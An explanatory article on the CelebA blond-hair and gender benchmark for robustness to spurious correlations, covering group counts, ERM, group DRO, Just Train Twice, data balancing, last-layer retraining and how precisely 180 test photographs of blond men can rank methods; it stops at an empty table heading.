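# CelebA's blond-hair and gender correlation as a test of robustness to spurious correlations

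## The dataset, the hair-colour task and its four groups

CelebA is a public collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels such as Smiling, Eyeglasses, Blond_Hair and Male. Computer vision researchers built it to train and test programs that recognise facial features. Since 2019 it has also been used to study robustness, which is whether a machine learning system keeps working when the patterns in its training data no longer hold. Researchers train a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) to tell blond hair from other hair, then measure its accuracy on blond men. Nearly all the blond people in CelebA are labelled female, so a classifier could do well on most photographs by picking out women, but it would then misclassify blond men. Researchers still use the test. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, used CelebA as one of three standard datasets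 to evaluate a method that generates extra training images.

### Where the photographs and labels came from

In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) created CelebA to help predict facial attributes from ordinary pictures. Pose, lighting and how much of the face is hidden vary widely in such pictures, and the labelled datasets of the time were small. They selected images from CelebFaces, a face-recognition dataset, and ended up with more than eight million attribute labels, which they put at 20 times the size of the largest previous public dataset. Their paper appeared at a 2015 conference, and later work usually dates the dataset to that year.

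The paper describes CelebA as ten thousand people with twenty images each. The official download page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, gives the exact totals of 202,599 images and 10,177 identities, where an identity is a set of photographs labelled as the same person. MMLAB, the laboratory at the Chinese University of Hong Kong that distributes the data, took the images from the internet and allows their use only for non-commercial research.

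Liu and colleagues wrote only that a professional labelling company had annotated each image with the forty attributes and five key points on the face. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) audited the dataset in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* and noted that the original paper does not describe the labelling procedure or estimate how consistent or accurate the labels are. The annotators' definition of "blond", if they had one, is therefore unknown. The attribute list has separate entries for black, brown and grey hair and for baldness, so a "no" under Blond_Hair can mean any of these, and presumably also red hair or hair hidden under a hat.

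Liu and colleagues divided the images by person. They used photographs of the first eight thousand people, about 160,000 images, to train their neural networks, those of another thousand to train the final classifiers on top of the networks, and those of the last thousand for testing. Researchers today use the same three groups as a training set, a validation set (for choosing settings such as the length of training) and a test set. Dividing by person keeps a network from scoring well in the test by recognising people from the training set. Each celebrity has about twenty photographs, so a random division of single photographs would put almost everyone in both sets.

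This protection depends on the identities being right, and some are wrong. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier effort to clean the identity groupings, which left 197,477 images of 9,996 people, about 2.5% fewer images than the original. They checked 100 identities in the cleaned version by hand and still found a few errors. A celebrity filed under two identities could in principle appear in both training and test data. Robustness researchers still use the original collection and its official split.

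Blond hair was one of the easier CelebA attributes to predict, judged by overall accuracy. Liu and colleagues, who created the dataset, proposed a system that reached 95% accuracy on Blond_Hair and 98% on Male, against an average of 87% over all 40 attributes. These figures cover every test photograph, and fewer than one in a hundred shows a blond man, so errors on blond men barely affect them.

### From attribute prediction to a robustness test

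In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) put the dataset to a second use, as a test of robustness to spurious correlations. They observed that a model can be accurate on average and still consistently fail on rare or atypical examples. One cause they identified was spurious correlation, a statistical link in the data between the label to be predicted and a feature that does not define it. In CelebA, the Blond_Hair label is linked to the Male label. Gender is not part of the definition of blond hair, but nearly all the photographs labelled blond are also labelled female. This link is real in the data, and it is called spurious because it can fail for any given person without changing the colour of that person's hair.

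A shortcut is a feature that a trained model relies on in place of the one that defines the task, and it stops working when the correlation breaks. Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, describe this as a model taking the path of least resistance. For the hair-colour task, the shortcut would be face shape, make-up or anything else in the picture that tends to separate women from men. Counting labels can show that the correlation exists, but not that a particular network relies on it. The literature often moves quickly from the first claim to the second. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, expect a model to pick up gender as a spurious feature because blond men are so scarce in the training data.

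Sagawa and colleagues took Blond_Hair as the target, the label the classifier has to predict, and Male as the spurious attribute. The classifier receives only the photograph, not the Male label, so gender can influence its output only through what is visible in the picture. The researchers use the Male label to sort the photographs when they score the results, and some training methods also use it during training. Their paper calls the two classes "blond" and "dark". "Dark" is imprecise because a "no" under Blond_Hair can cover more than dark hair, and later papers mostly write "not blond".

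CelebA was one of three tasks in that paper, alongside Waterbirds and MultiNLI. To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. They put 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land in the training images, so a model could use the background to guess the type of bird. The researchers chose both the misleading feature and the strength of its correlation with bird type. MultiNLI is a collection of sentence pairs, and the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nothing" are unusually common in the contradictory pairs because of how crowd workers wrote the sentences.

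The correlation in CelebA occurs naturally. Sagawa and colleagues said they included the dataset because recognition models can learn associations between a label and demographic information such as gender or ethnicity, and they wanted to examine this on real faces. They did not argue generally for testing on natural correlations as well as constructed ones, and in describing the task they did not explain why they chose this pair of attributes from the many that 40 labels allow. Later users have made the general argument. Chakraborty and colleagues present CelebA as a test on a real-world dataset, in contrast with Waterbirds and a set of artificially coloured digits, both of which they call synthetic. Luo and colleagues draw the same distinction, and describe the correlations in CelebA as more heterogeneous than those in Waterbirds, where the artificial backgrounds match the annotated groups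 cleanly. The argument is reasonable, because a method that copes with pasted backgrounds may have benefited from how tidy they are, and a dataset not designed for the purpose is a useful check on that.

Because the correlation in CelebA occurs naturally, researchers have less control over it than over the one in Waterbirds. The researchers who made the Waterbirds images could balance the backgrounds in the validation and test sets, so even the smallest groups have 642 test images each. They could not produce more photographs of blond men, so the CelebA test set is about as unbalanced as its training set. It is also impossible to swap the gender in a CelebA photograph and leave the rest unchanged, as one can with a background, so the Male label is correlated with everything else that differs between pictures of men and pictures of women, including hair length.

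### The four groups

Two yes-or-no labels give four combinations, and so four groups. In this literature, a group is a set of images that share the same target label and the same value of the spurious attribute. CelebA has no separate label for women, so "female" means a "no" under Male. Likewise, "blond male group" means the images with a "yes" under both labels, though some of them may not show a man with blond hair.

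| Group | Training images | Share of training | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not blond, female | 71,629 | 44.0% | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| Not blond, male | 66,874 | 41.1% | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| Blond, female | 22,880 | 14.1% | 2,874 | 2,480 |
| Blond, male | 1,387 | 0.85% | 182 | 180 |
| Total | 162,770 | 100% | 19,867 | 19,962 |

Luo et al. and Chakraborty et al. both publish these counts, and their figures agree in every cell. The counts also match the training total and smallest group size that Sagawa et al. reported in 2019.

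Of the 24,267 training images with a blond label, 94% are in the female group and 6% in the male group. The images without a blond label are more evenly divided, at 52% female and 48% male. The gender imbalance is therefore almost entirely among the blond images, whereas in Waterbirds both kinds of bird appear on their matching background 95% of the time. The training set has about 16 photographs of blond women and 52 of non-blond women for every photograph of a blond man.

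The group proportions are similar but not identical in the training, validation and test sets. Non-blond women, for example, make up 44% of the training images and 49% of the test images. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that the split was random, but randomly assigning individual photographs would be very unlikely to produce a gap of five percentage points in samples this large. Splitting by person can produce larger gaps, because all of a celebrity's photographs, about twenty each, go into the same set.

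### Average accuracy and worst-group accuracy

The group sizes matter because of how researchers ordinarily train a classifier. The standard procedure is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. A loss function assigns each prediction a penalty that grows with the error, and training adjusts the parameters of the model until the average penalty over all training images is as small as possible. With $n$ images $x_i$, their labels $y_i$, model parameters $\theta$ and loss $\ell$, the procedure looks for

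$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i)).$$

Nothing in this formula refers to groups, but the groups enter through their sizes. If $L$ stands for the average loss within a group, the quantity that ERM minimises on CelebA is

$$0.440\, L_{\text{not blond, female}} + 0.411\, L_{\text{not blond, male}} + 0.141\, L_{\text{blond, female}} + 0.0085\, L_{\text{blond, male}}.$$

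An improvement on the blond male group therefore counts about one fiftieth as much as an equal improvement on non-blond women. ERM will often favour a change to the model that helps slightly on the three large groups and does great harm on the small one. Weighting the four groups equally would raise the last coefficient roughly 29-fold, from 0.0085 to 0.25.

Average accuracy can also hide a classifier's failure on a small group. A classifier that labels every photograph "not blond" is right on 138,503 of the 162,770 training images (85%) and on 87% of the test images. The 95% that Liu and colleagues reported for Blond_Hair is less impressive by comparison. A classifier that was wrong about all 180 test photographs of blond men but right about every other one would have an average accuracy of 99.1%.

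For this reason Sagawa and colleagues also reported worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest of the accuracies computed separately for the four groups. The classifier that always outputs "not blond" scores 100% on both non-blond groups and zero on both blond groups, so its worst-group accuracy is zero. The second classifier also scores zero, but only because it misclassifies every blond man. The worst group can differ from one classifier to another. If a training method improved accuracy on blond men so much that non-blond women became the group with the lowest accuracy, the score would be the accuracy on non-blond women.

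Sagawa and colleagues built their training method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), on the same idea. In place of the average loss it minimises the largest of the group losses,

$$\max_{g} \; L_g,$$

where $g$ runs over the four groups. To do so it needs to know the group of every training image, and for CelebA that means it needs the Male label as well as the Blond_Hair label. It does not need the group of a test photograph to make a prediction.

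The blond male group, in the last row of the table, has only 182 validation photographs and 180 test photographs, and both sets affect the results. In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to choose when to stop training, so the 182 validation photographs help determine which classifier is tested. For most ordinarily trained classifiers, accuracy on the 180 test photographs is then the headline score.

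## What training methods score, and how precisely 180 photographs can measure it

Sagawa and colleagues began their 2019 experiments with ordinary training (ERM). They trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network that had already learned from other photographs, on CelebA for 50 epochs (passes through the training images). The finished classifier was right on 94.8% of the test photographs overall, but on only 41.1% of those in the blond male group. On the training photographs, it was right at least 99.9% of the time in every group, including the 1,387 photographs of blond men.

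*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) reports its own ERM classifier's accuracy on all four groups, which was 47.2% on blond men, 89.1% on blond women, 95.1% on non-blond women and 99.3% on non-blond men. The errors follow the correlation, with blond men misclassified most often and non-blond men hardly ever.

### Why published ERM scores differ

The 41.1% is one of four worst-group accuracies for ERM in the 2019 paper. Sagawa and colleagues got 25.0% when they stopped training after one epoch, and 37.8% when they trained with a much stronger penalty on large network weights. They got 47.8% when they searched over several penalties and stopping points and kept the classifier with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation set. Average accuracy varied much less across the four, from 94.6% to 95.8%.

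Later papers widen the range. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) reported 46.9% for ERM, *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reported 45%, and *HSFM* (Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) reported 30.6%. At the high end, *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) reported 79.7% with the same type of network and the same loss.

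Most of this variation probably comes from tuning. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, weight penalty and batch size, trained for up to 60 epochs, and kept the combination and epoch with the highest accuracy on the worst validation group. Their five best ERM settings scored between 75.4% and 80.8%. The best of these used a weight penalty of 0.1 and a batch size of 128. Sagawa and colleagues used the same two values in the run that scored 37.8%, but with a tenth of the learning rate and without choosing the best epoch. Idrissi and colleagues do not explain the gap. Their results table also gives no average accuracies, so it is unclear whether their classifier's higher accuracy on the small group came at the expense of accuracy on the large ones.

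A method's reported gain over ERM therefore depends heavily on which paper's ERM baseline is used. The main remedy in the 2019 paper beat that paper's tuned baseline by 41 points. When Idrissi and colleagues compared the same remedy with their own baseline, the gain was 7 points.

### Group DRO

That remedy was group DRO, which minimises the largest of the four group losses. A maximum is awkward to optimise directly, because the training signal jumps whenever a different group becomes the worst. Sagawa and colleagues rewrote the problem with a weight $q_g$ for each group, where the weights are never negative and add up to one:

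$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g \, L_g(\theta).$$

For a fixed network, the sum is largest when all the weight sits on the group with the highest loss, so this is the same problem as before. It now has two sets of quantities to adjust, and the algorithm alternates between them. First it raises the weight of the groups that are doing badly:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \, e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{h} q_h \, e^{\eta L_h}}.$$

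Then it adjusts the network a little to reduce the loss under the new weights. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, the loss is 2 on blond men and 0.1 on everyone else, and $\eta$ is 0.1. After one update the weight on blond men is about 0.29 and the other three are about 0.24 each. If blond men remain the worst group, their weight keeps growing. Once the network improves on them, the growth slows and another group's weight can become the largest. An earlier version of group DRO focused at each step on the group that was currently worst, but Sagawa and colleagues found that gradual updates were more stable. Their procedure took less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

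In the first attempt on CelebA, group DRO scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as ERM. A network as large as a ResNet-50 can fit every training photograph, so the loss is close to zero in all four groups and group DRO has nothing to correct. The failure on blond men appears only on new photographs, which the training objective does not include.

Sagawa and colleagues avoided this by raising the weight penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1, which stopped the network from fitting every training photograph. The network then had to make some errors in training, and the objective determined which groups they fell in. ERM classified only 40.4% of the small group's training photographs and 37.8% of its test photographs correctly, compared with 93.4% and 86.7% for group DRO. Stopping after one epoch had a similar effect, with small-group accuracy of 25.0% for ERM and 88.3% for group DRO.

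They also tried adding a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group, where $n_g$ is the number of training photographs in the group and $C$ is a constant the researcher chooses. Small groups are easier to memorise, so the term pushes the algorithm towards a lower training loss on them. It is about seven times as large for blond men as for non-blond women. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 86.7% to 87.8%. The best group DRO classifier from the full search had a worst-group accuracy of 88.9% and an average accuracy of 92.9%, which was two points below ERM's average.

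Group DRO uses the Male label in training, and the full search also used it on the validation set to choose the settings. The labels don't have to describe the groups perfectly. Sagawa and colleagues also withheld the Male label and replaced it with Wearing_Lipstick and four irrelevant attributes, such as Eyeglasses. With 64 groups defined this way, the classifier still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original four groups.

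Other researchers have reported lower scores for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues got 86.9%, and *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* reports 80% with complete group labels, nearly nine points below the 2019 figure.

### Just Train Twice

Labelling the spurious attribute on every training image is expensive, and most datasets lack these labels. Just Train Twice, a method from Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, tries to find the photographs that need more weight in training without using such labels. The researcher trains an ordinary classifier briefly and lists the training photographs it gets wrong, then trains a second classifier on the full set with each listed photograph repeated many times. The first round of training has to stop early because a fully trained classifier would make almost no errors on the training set, which would leave the list nearly empty.

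On CelebA the list included 94.7% of the blond men in the training set, but they made up only 9.4% of it, which implies that it held about 14,000 photographs. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues also reported how over-represented each group was, and those figures imply that about three quarters of the list were blond women. The researchers suggest that this is because blond hair itself is uncommon in the data, at 15% of the training images. For this task, Just Train Twice therefore mostly gives extra weight to blond people in general, and some additional weight to blond men.

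Just Train Twice (JTT) scored 81.1% on the worst group, with an average of 88.0%. It used group labels to choose its settings, but not in training. When the settings were chosen by average validation accuracy instead, its worst-group score fell to 40.6%, below the paper's ERM baseline. Idrissi and colleagues later measured a worst-group score of 75.6% for JTT, which was also below their own ERM score. The standard deviation was 7.7 points over five runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training.

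### Balancing the groups

Idrissi and colleagues asked how much of the improvement came from balancing the data. In subsampling, the researcher cuts every group to the size of the smallest before training. On CelebA that leaves 1,387 photographs per group and 5,548 in all, about 3% of the training set. In reweighting, the researcher keeps every photograph but draws from the four groups equally often, so the network sees the same blond men repeatedly. Researchers can also use either method to balance blond and non-blond photographs while ignoring gender, which requires no Male labels in training.

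Subsampling the four groups gave 85.6% and reweighting them gave 84.3%, compared with 86.9% for group DRO in the same study. Using hair colour alone, reweighting gave 82.9% and subsampling gave 79.9%. Standard deviations over five runs ranged from 1.1 to 3.3 points for these methods. On CelebA, the differences among the three methods that used group labels were not statistically significant, nor were the differences among the methods that didn't use them.

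Group DRO's small advantage may still be real, since five runs per method are too few to reliably detect a gap of one or two points. Subsampling's result is harder to dismiss, because it discarded 97% of the training photographs and still scored within 1.3 points of a method that used them all. Idrissi and colleagues suggested that either the task is too easy or the methods that keep all the data use it poorly. They also asked whether such benchmarks represent a real problem, and whether they leave room to outperform simple balancing. A high score on CelebA shows at least that a method has dealt with the imbalance in group sizes. It is weak evidence of anything more sophisticated, partly because balancing also makes a classifier more likely to answer "blond".

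Idrissi and colleagues also measured separately how much group labels help in training and in choosing settings. Averaged over four benchmarks, group DRO scored 80.5%, and the best method that used no group labels in training scored 76.2%. Using the labels in training therefore added about four points, and the gap on CelebA alone was also four points. When they instead chose settings by average validation accuracy, which requires no group labels, the four-benchmark scores fell by between 10 points (group subsampling) and 24 points (subsampling by class), with group DRO losing 15.

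Methods described as working "without group labels" still require someone to know in advance that gender is the attribute to worry about and to label the validation photographs for it. In a real application, neither may be possible. Because developers use these labels to choose settings, a CelebA score reflects that search as well as the method, and two methods are comparable only if their developers searched equally hard with the same labels.

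### Retraining the last layer

A network such as ResNet-50 turns a photograph into a long list of numbers, called features, and its last layer adds these up with different weights to decide between "blond" and "not blond". Kirichenko and colleagues proposed keeping the features of an ordinary ERM classifier and replacing only this last layer. They took all 182 photographs of blond men in the validation set, drew 182 at random from each of the other groups, and fitted a new last layer to these 728 photographs. They did this ten times with different random draws and averaged the weights. Since 728 photographs are few compared with the number of features, they added a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and chose its strength using half of the validation set.

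The method scored 88.3% on the worst group, up from 46.9% for the starting classifier, and 91.3% on average. The classifier's features did not change, so they must already have contained enough information to recognise most blond men. The method needs no group labels for the training set, but it fits the new layer to group-labelled validation photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues defended this by arguing that nearly every competing method already uses those labels for tuning, and that a practitioner who has them may as well train on them.

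Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, tried to keep the benefit while using group labels only for selection. They set aside a fifth of the training data and retrained the last layer on it, giving more weight to photographs for which the original classifier had assigned the correct answer a low probability. This scored 82.0%, and using the true group labels to balance the weights raised the score to 86%.

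They traced the shortfall to the blond women. The original classifier does worst on blond men and second worst on blond women, but there are 16 times as many blond women, so a rule that emphasises hard photographs gives most of its weight to the women. Qiu and colleagues trained a small neural network to find a better rule using only the correct label and the classifier's output, but it could not balance the groups either. The error list in Just Train Twice has the same weakness. Correct-n-Contrast, a more elaborate method, also trains a second network, but trains it to give similar features to photographs that share a hair colour. It reportedly reaches 88.8% without group labels in training, so the limit seems to apply to reweighting and not to every method of this kind.

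### A 2026 results table, and the versions of the task behind it

All the scores above except one ERM baseline date from 2023 or earlier. The method that Parast and colleagues introduced in March 2026 also starts from a frozen ERM network. It fits a last layer to the stored features of a sample of training photographs. It then finds the 256 validation photographs of each hair colour on which that layer does worst, and alters the stored training features so that a layer fitted to them would do better on those photographs. It repeats this cycle for 20 epochs. The method uses group labels only to choose settings, though its training signal comes partly from the same validation photographs.

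| Method | Group labels used in training | Group labels used to choose settings | Worst group (%) | Average (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | Validation set | 47.8 | 94.9 | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
| ERM | None | Validation set | 79.7 | Not given | Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 |
| ERM | None | None | 30.6 | 95.8 | Parast and colleagues, 2026 |
| Just Train Twice | None | Validation set | 81.1 | 88.0 | Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021 |
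| Reweighting by hair colour | None | Validation set | 82.9 | Not given | Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 |
| Last layer, hard photographs weighted up | None | Validation set | 82.0 | 91.3 | Qiu and colleagues, 2023 |
| Reweighting by group | Training set | Validation set | 84.3 | Not given | Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 |
| Subsampling by group | Training set | Validation set | 85.6 | Not given | Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 |
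| Group DRO | Training set | Validation set | 86.9 | Not given | Idrissi and colleagues, 2021 |
| Group DRO | Training set | Validation set | 88.9 | 92.9 | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 |
| Last layer, group-balanced | Validation set | Validation set | 88.3 | 91.3 | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 |
| HSFM | None | Validation set | 89.2 | 90.6 | Parast and colleagues, 2026 |

The 2026 method scored 89.2%. In the same comparison, Parast and colleagues list 88.9% for group DRO and 89.3% for LISA, both of which need group labels on the training set. Since 2019, the top score has barely changed, but methods now need less labelling to get close to it.

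Even these small differences mix different versions of the task. Parast and colleagues describe a balanced training set, taken from an earlier paper, that keeps all 24,267 blond images and cuts the non-blond ones from 138,503 to the same number. Blond men then make up 2.9% of the training data instead of 0.85%. The validation and test sets are unchanged. But the scores listed for group DRO, Just Train Twice and last-layer retraining match, to the decimal, those that their inventors obtained on the full training set. Parast and colleagues say they copied these scores from the earlier paper because the experimental settings were the same. It appears that the new method was trained on the balanced set and several of its competitors on the full one. Class balancing is itself a partial remedy, so this could favour the new method.

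The same paper contains a second variant, CelebA*, for experiments with CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text. The CelebA* training set has 5,000 blond women, 5,000 non-blond men, 100 blond men and 100 non-blond women, so hair colour and gender are correlated in both directions, as bird and background are in Waterbirds. The test set has 100 photographs per group. ERM scored 50.0% on the worst group and the new method scored 81.0%, but these scores are not comparable with those on the standard task.

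### What 180 photographs can resolve

The test set has 180 photographs of blond men, so each one accounts for 0.56 percentage points of accuracy on that group. The 2019 scores correspond to 160 correct classifications for group DRO, 150 for group reweighting and 86 for tuned ERM.

If the 180 are treated as a random sample of all the photographs of blond men that might have been in the test, the usual formula gives the uncertainty. For an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ independent photographs, the standard error is

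$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.88 \times 0.12}{180}} \approx 0.024.$$

A classifier that scores 88% has a standard error of 2.4 points and a 95% interval of roughly 83% to 93%. Most of the competitive methods in the table score within that interval. The difference between 88% and 90% is 3.6 photographs. Reliably distinguishing two such classifiers on independent samples would take about 3,800 photographs of blond men for each, but CelebA contains only 1,749 across its training, validation and test sets.

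Sampling error cannot explain a difference as large as the 74 photographs between tuned ERM and group DRO in the 2019 paper. The benchmark can therefore show that a remedy works, but it cannot rank the good remedies. Label errors make it even less precise, because a perfect classifier would lose points on any photograph the annotators mislabeled.

The calculation assumes that blond men are the worst group, which may not be true for the strongest methods. The 2026 method's average accuracy is only 1.4 points above its worst-group accuracy, so its four groups must have similar accuracies. If the lowest-scoring group were non-blond women, with 9,767 test photographs, the standard error would be about 0.3 points. But the lowest of several similar scores tends to be below the true accuracy of any of the groups, because it is likely to be a score that chance has lowered.

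Comparing two classifiers photograph by photograph is more sensitive than comparing their totals, because photographs that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing to the difference. In 2019, group DRO classified ten more of the same 180 photographs correctly than reweighting did. If the two disagreed on only ten photographs, and group DRO got all ten right, equally good classifiers would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.2% of the time. If they disagreed on thirty and split them twenty to ten, the figure would be about 10%, and the lead would be unconvincing. The published totals fit either case, so researchers would have to release the individual predictions to settle the question.

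A paired test, which compares two methods on the same photographs, can't show a significant difference at the conventional 5% level if the methods disagree on fewer than six photographs, even if every disagreement favors the same method. Six of the 180 photographs are 3.3 percentage points, so no paired test on this group can confirm a two-point improvement at that level.

Averaging over several seeds reduces a different source of error, the randomness in training. Training orders the photographs and sets the starting values of new layers at random, so the same recipe can produce noticeably different classifiers. For Just Train Twice, Idrissi and colleagues found a standard deviation of 7.7 points, or about 14 of the 180 photographs. But every run is tested on the same 180 photographs, so if these happen to be unusually easy, or to favor one method, more runs won't correct the error.

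Papers often report only the variation between training runs. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020), for example, computed its 95% intervals on CelebA from the spread between five runs. With a standard deviation of 1.1 points, that formula gives an interval of about plus or minus one point, even though sampling alone gives 4.7 points. The 2019 paper did report the sampling error, listing group DRO as 88.9 with 2.3 in brackets. The same 2.3 appears in a 2026 table by Parast and colleagues, but the caption describes it as the spread over three random seeds, so a reader would mistake sampling error for variation between training runs.

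### When several photographs show the same man

The sampling formula also assumes that the 180 photographs are independent, which they probably are not. The official split keeps each celebrity's twenty or so photographs together, so as few as nine men could supply the whole test group. The real number is presumably higher, since many of them will have darker hair in some of their pictures. Published group tables, including those of Chakraborty and colleagues, give the number of photographs rather than people, but anyone could count the men using CelebA's identity labels.

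A classifier that fails on one photograph of a man is likely to fail on others with the same hair and face, so a second photograph adds less information than a new person would. With $m$ photographs of each man and a correlation $\rho$ between the results on them, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If there were three photographs per man and the correlation were 0.5, the 180 photographs would carry as much information as 90 independent ones, and the 95% interval around 88% would widen from ±4.7 to ±6.7 points. Those two values are only illustrative, but any positive correlation would widen the interval. It would also weaken paired tests, because six disagreements over pictures of one actor are closer to one observation than to six. Researchers could account for this by calculating the interval from resampled people instead of resampled photographs.

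### Choosing a classifier on 182 photographs

The validation set has 182 blond men, so it measures worst-group accuracy about as imprecisely as the test set does. A researcher may use it to compare dozens of settings, each at many stopping points, and keep whichever has the highest worst-group accuracy. If 50 classifiers with a true accuracy of 86% were each tested on a separate sample of this size, the best would score nearly 92% by luck. In practice they are all tested on the same photographs and tend to make the same errors, so the inflation is smaller. It does not carry over into the reported score as long as the researcher leaves the test set alone until the end. But the choice among the better settings still depends partly on which 182 photographs happen to be in the validation set.

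Sagawa and colleagues warned that tuning for worst-group accuracy would probably be noisier on a skewed validation set. Kirichenko and colleagues rely even more on the 182 validation photographs, because their method uses half of them to set the penalty and then fits the last layer to all of them.

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues cut the validation set to a fifth, a tenth and a twentieth of its size to test how small it could get, and chose the settings for Just Train Twice again each time. The smallest version had 993 photographs, including about nine blond men if the cut kept the proportions, so each of those nine counted for about eleven percentage points of accuracy on that group. The test scores were 81.1%, 81.1% and 82.2%, against 81.1% with the full set. The repeated 81.1% suggests that the same settings were chosen in those cases. A handful of blond men was apparently enough to reject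 the settings that score 40%, and rejecting those provides most of the benefit of group labels. Nine photographs are still too few to rank the settings that score around 80%.

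## What gender alone can tell a classifier about hair colour

Ordinarily trained classifiers often misclassify blond men, and the usual explanation is that they rely on gender. They might do this in two ways. A classifier might use gender as a shortcut, labelling women blond and men not blond regardless of their hair. Or it might classify by hair colour and use gender only when the hair colour is ambiguous, much as a doctor who cannot decide between two illnesses leans towards the more common one. Gender would then supply a background rate, which is how common the blond label is among people of that gender in the data.

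A classifier that predicted hair colour from gender alone would do worst on blond men, missing even those with bright yellow hair. A classifier that used the hair itself, and gender only as a guide to how common blond hair is among men and women, would also do worst on blond men, but it would mainly miss those whose hair colour is ambiguous.

### Gender as the only evidence

Of the 94,509 training images labelled female, 22,880 (24.2%) are also labelled blond, compared with 1,387 (2.0%) of the 68,261 labelled male. Idrissi and colleagues give both percentages and attribute the spurious correlation to the difference between them. Because both percentages are well below half, a classifier given only a person's gender would make the fewest errors by predicting "not blond" for everyone, and it would be right on 85% of the training images. If it predicted "blond" for every woman and "not blond"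 for every man, it would be right on only 55%. In Waterbirds, by contrast, a model that uses only the background can reach 95% accuracy, as Qiu and colleagues point out.

In CelebA, 24% of women are blond, which is the relevant figure for a classifier inferring hair colour from gender. Qiu and colleagues instead note that about 94% of the blond images are female, and write that models rely on gender "as a result". That figure makes the correlation sound stronger, but it measures how well blond hair predicts gender.

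Published scores show that classifiers do not completely substitute gender for hair colour. The ordinary classifier in *Just Train Twice* correctly classified 95% of non-blond women, whereas a classifier that called every woman blond would have misclassified all of them.

Gender can still help a network reduce its loss during training, because cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, scores probabilities and not just final answers. A classifier that gives everyone a 15% chance of being blond has an average loss of 0.42, while one that gives women 24% and men 2% has a loss of 0.36. Ordinary training therefore rewards a network for picking up gender, even though both classifiers would answer "not blond" every time.

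### Adding the evidence of the hair

Bayes' rule shows how gender and hair should combine. It is simplest in log-odds. The odds of blond are the probability of "blond" divided by the probability of "not blond", and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. Zero means an even chance, and negative values favour "not blond". If $h$ is what the photograph shows of the hair and $g$ is the gender, then

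$$\log\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid h,g)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid h,g)} = \log\frac{P(h\mid\text{blond})}{P(h\mid\text{not blond})} + \log\frac{P(\text{blond}\mid g)}{P(\text{not blond}\mid g)}.$$

The first term on the right is the hair evidence, and the second is the prior log-odds, which come from the background rate. The formula assumes that the hair evidence is independent of gender once the colour is fixed, meaning that blond hair looks the same in photographs of men and women, and so does hair of other colours. This is unlikely to be exactly true. Men's hair is usually shorter and fills less of the picture, so it probably gives weaker evidence.

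The prior log-odds of blond hair are −1.14 for women and −3.88 for men. The odds are 15.4 times as high for women, a gap of 2.73 in log-odds. If the hair in a photograph has an appearance about 12 times as likely on a blond person as on someone else, it adds 2.5 to the log-odds. The total is then 1.36 for a woman, or about an 80% chance of blond, and −1.38 for a man, or about 20%, so the same hair would be classified as blond on the woman but not on the man.

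A calibrated classifier's probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of the photographs it scores at 80% carry the label. A calibrated classifier that also minimises average error should answer "blond" for a woman once the hair evidence passes 1.14, but for a man only once it passes 3.88. It will misclassify blond men whose hair evidence falls between these two values. This policy still maximises average accuracy, because four out of five men with evidence of +2.5 are not labelled blond.

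A rough calculation suggests how much of the measured failure the background rate could explain. It assumes that the hair evidence among blond people follows a bell curve, the same for men and women, with a variance of twice its mean, as calibration requires. In *Just Train Twice*, the ordinary classifier was right about 89% of blond women. For that share to pass the women's threshold of 1.14, the curve needs a mean of about 5.1. About 65% of blond men would then pass the men's threshold of 3.88, but the measured figure was 47%. On these assumptions, the background rate explains somewhat more than half of the 42-point difference between blond women and blond men, and something else must explain the rest. This split is only a rough guide because the model is crude (it predicts 97% accuracy on non-blond women, where the measured figure was 95%).

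### What balancing the data changes

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) splits a classifier's prediction into the evidence for the label, a term for the attribute (here, gender) and a term for the class. It lists CelebA as a case of both spurious correlation and class imbalance. The attribute and class terms add up to the prior log-odds of blond hair. The class term is −1.74 for everyone, because there are 5.7 non-blond images for every blond one. The attribute term is +0.60 for women and −2.13 for men.

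| Training data | Prior log-odds, women | Prior log-odds, men | Gap | Chance of blond at +2.5, women | Chance of blond at +2.5, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
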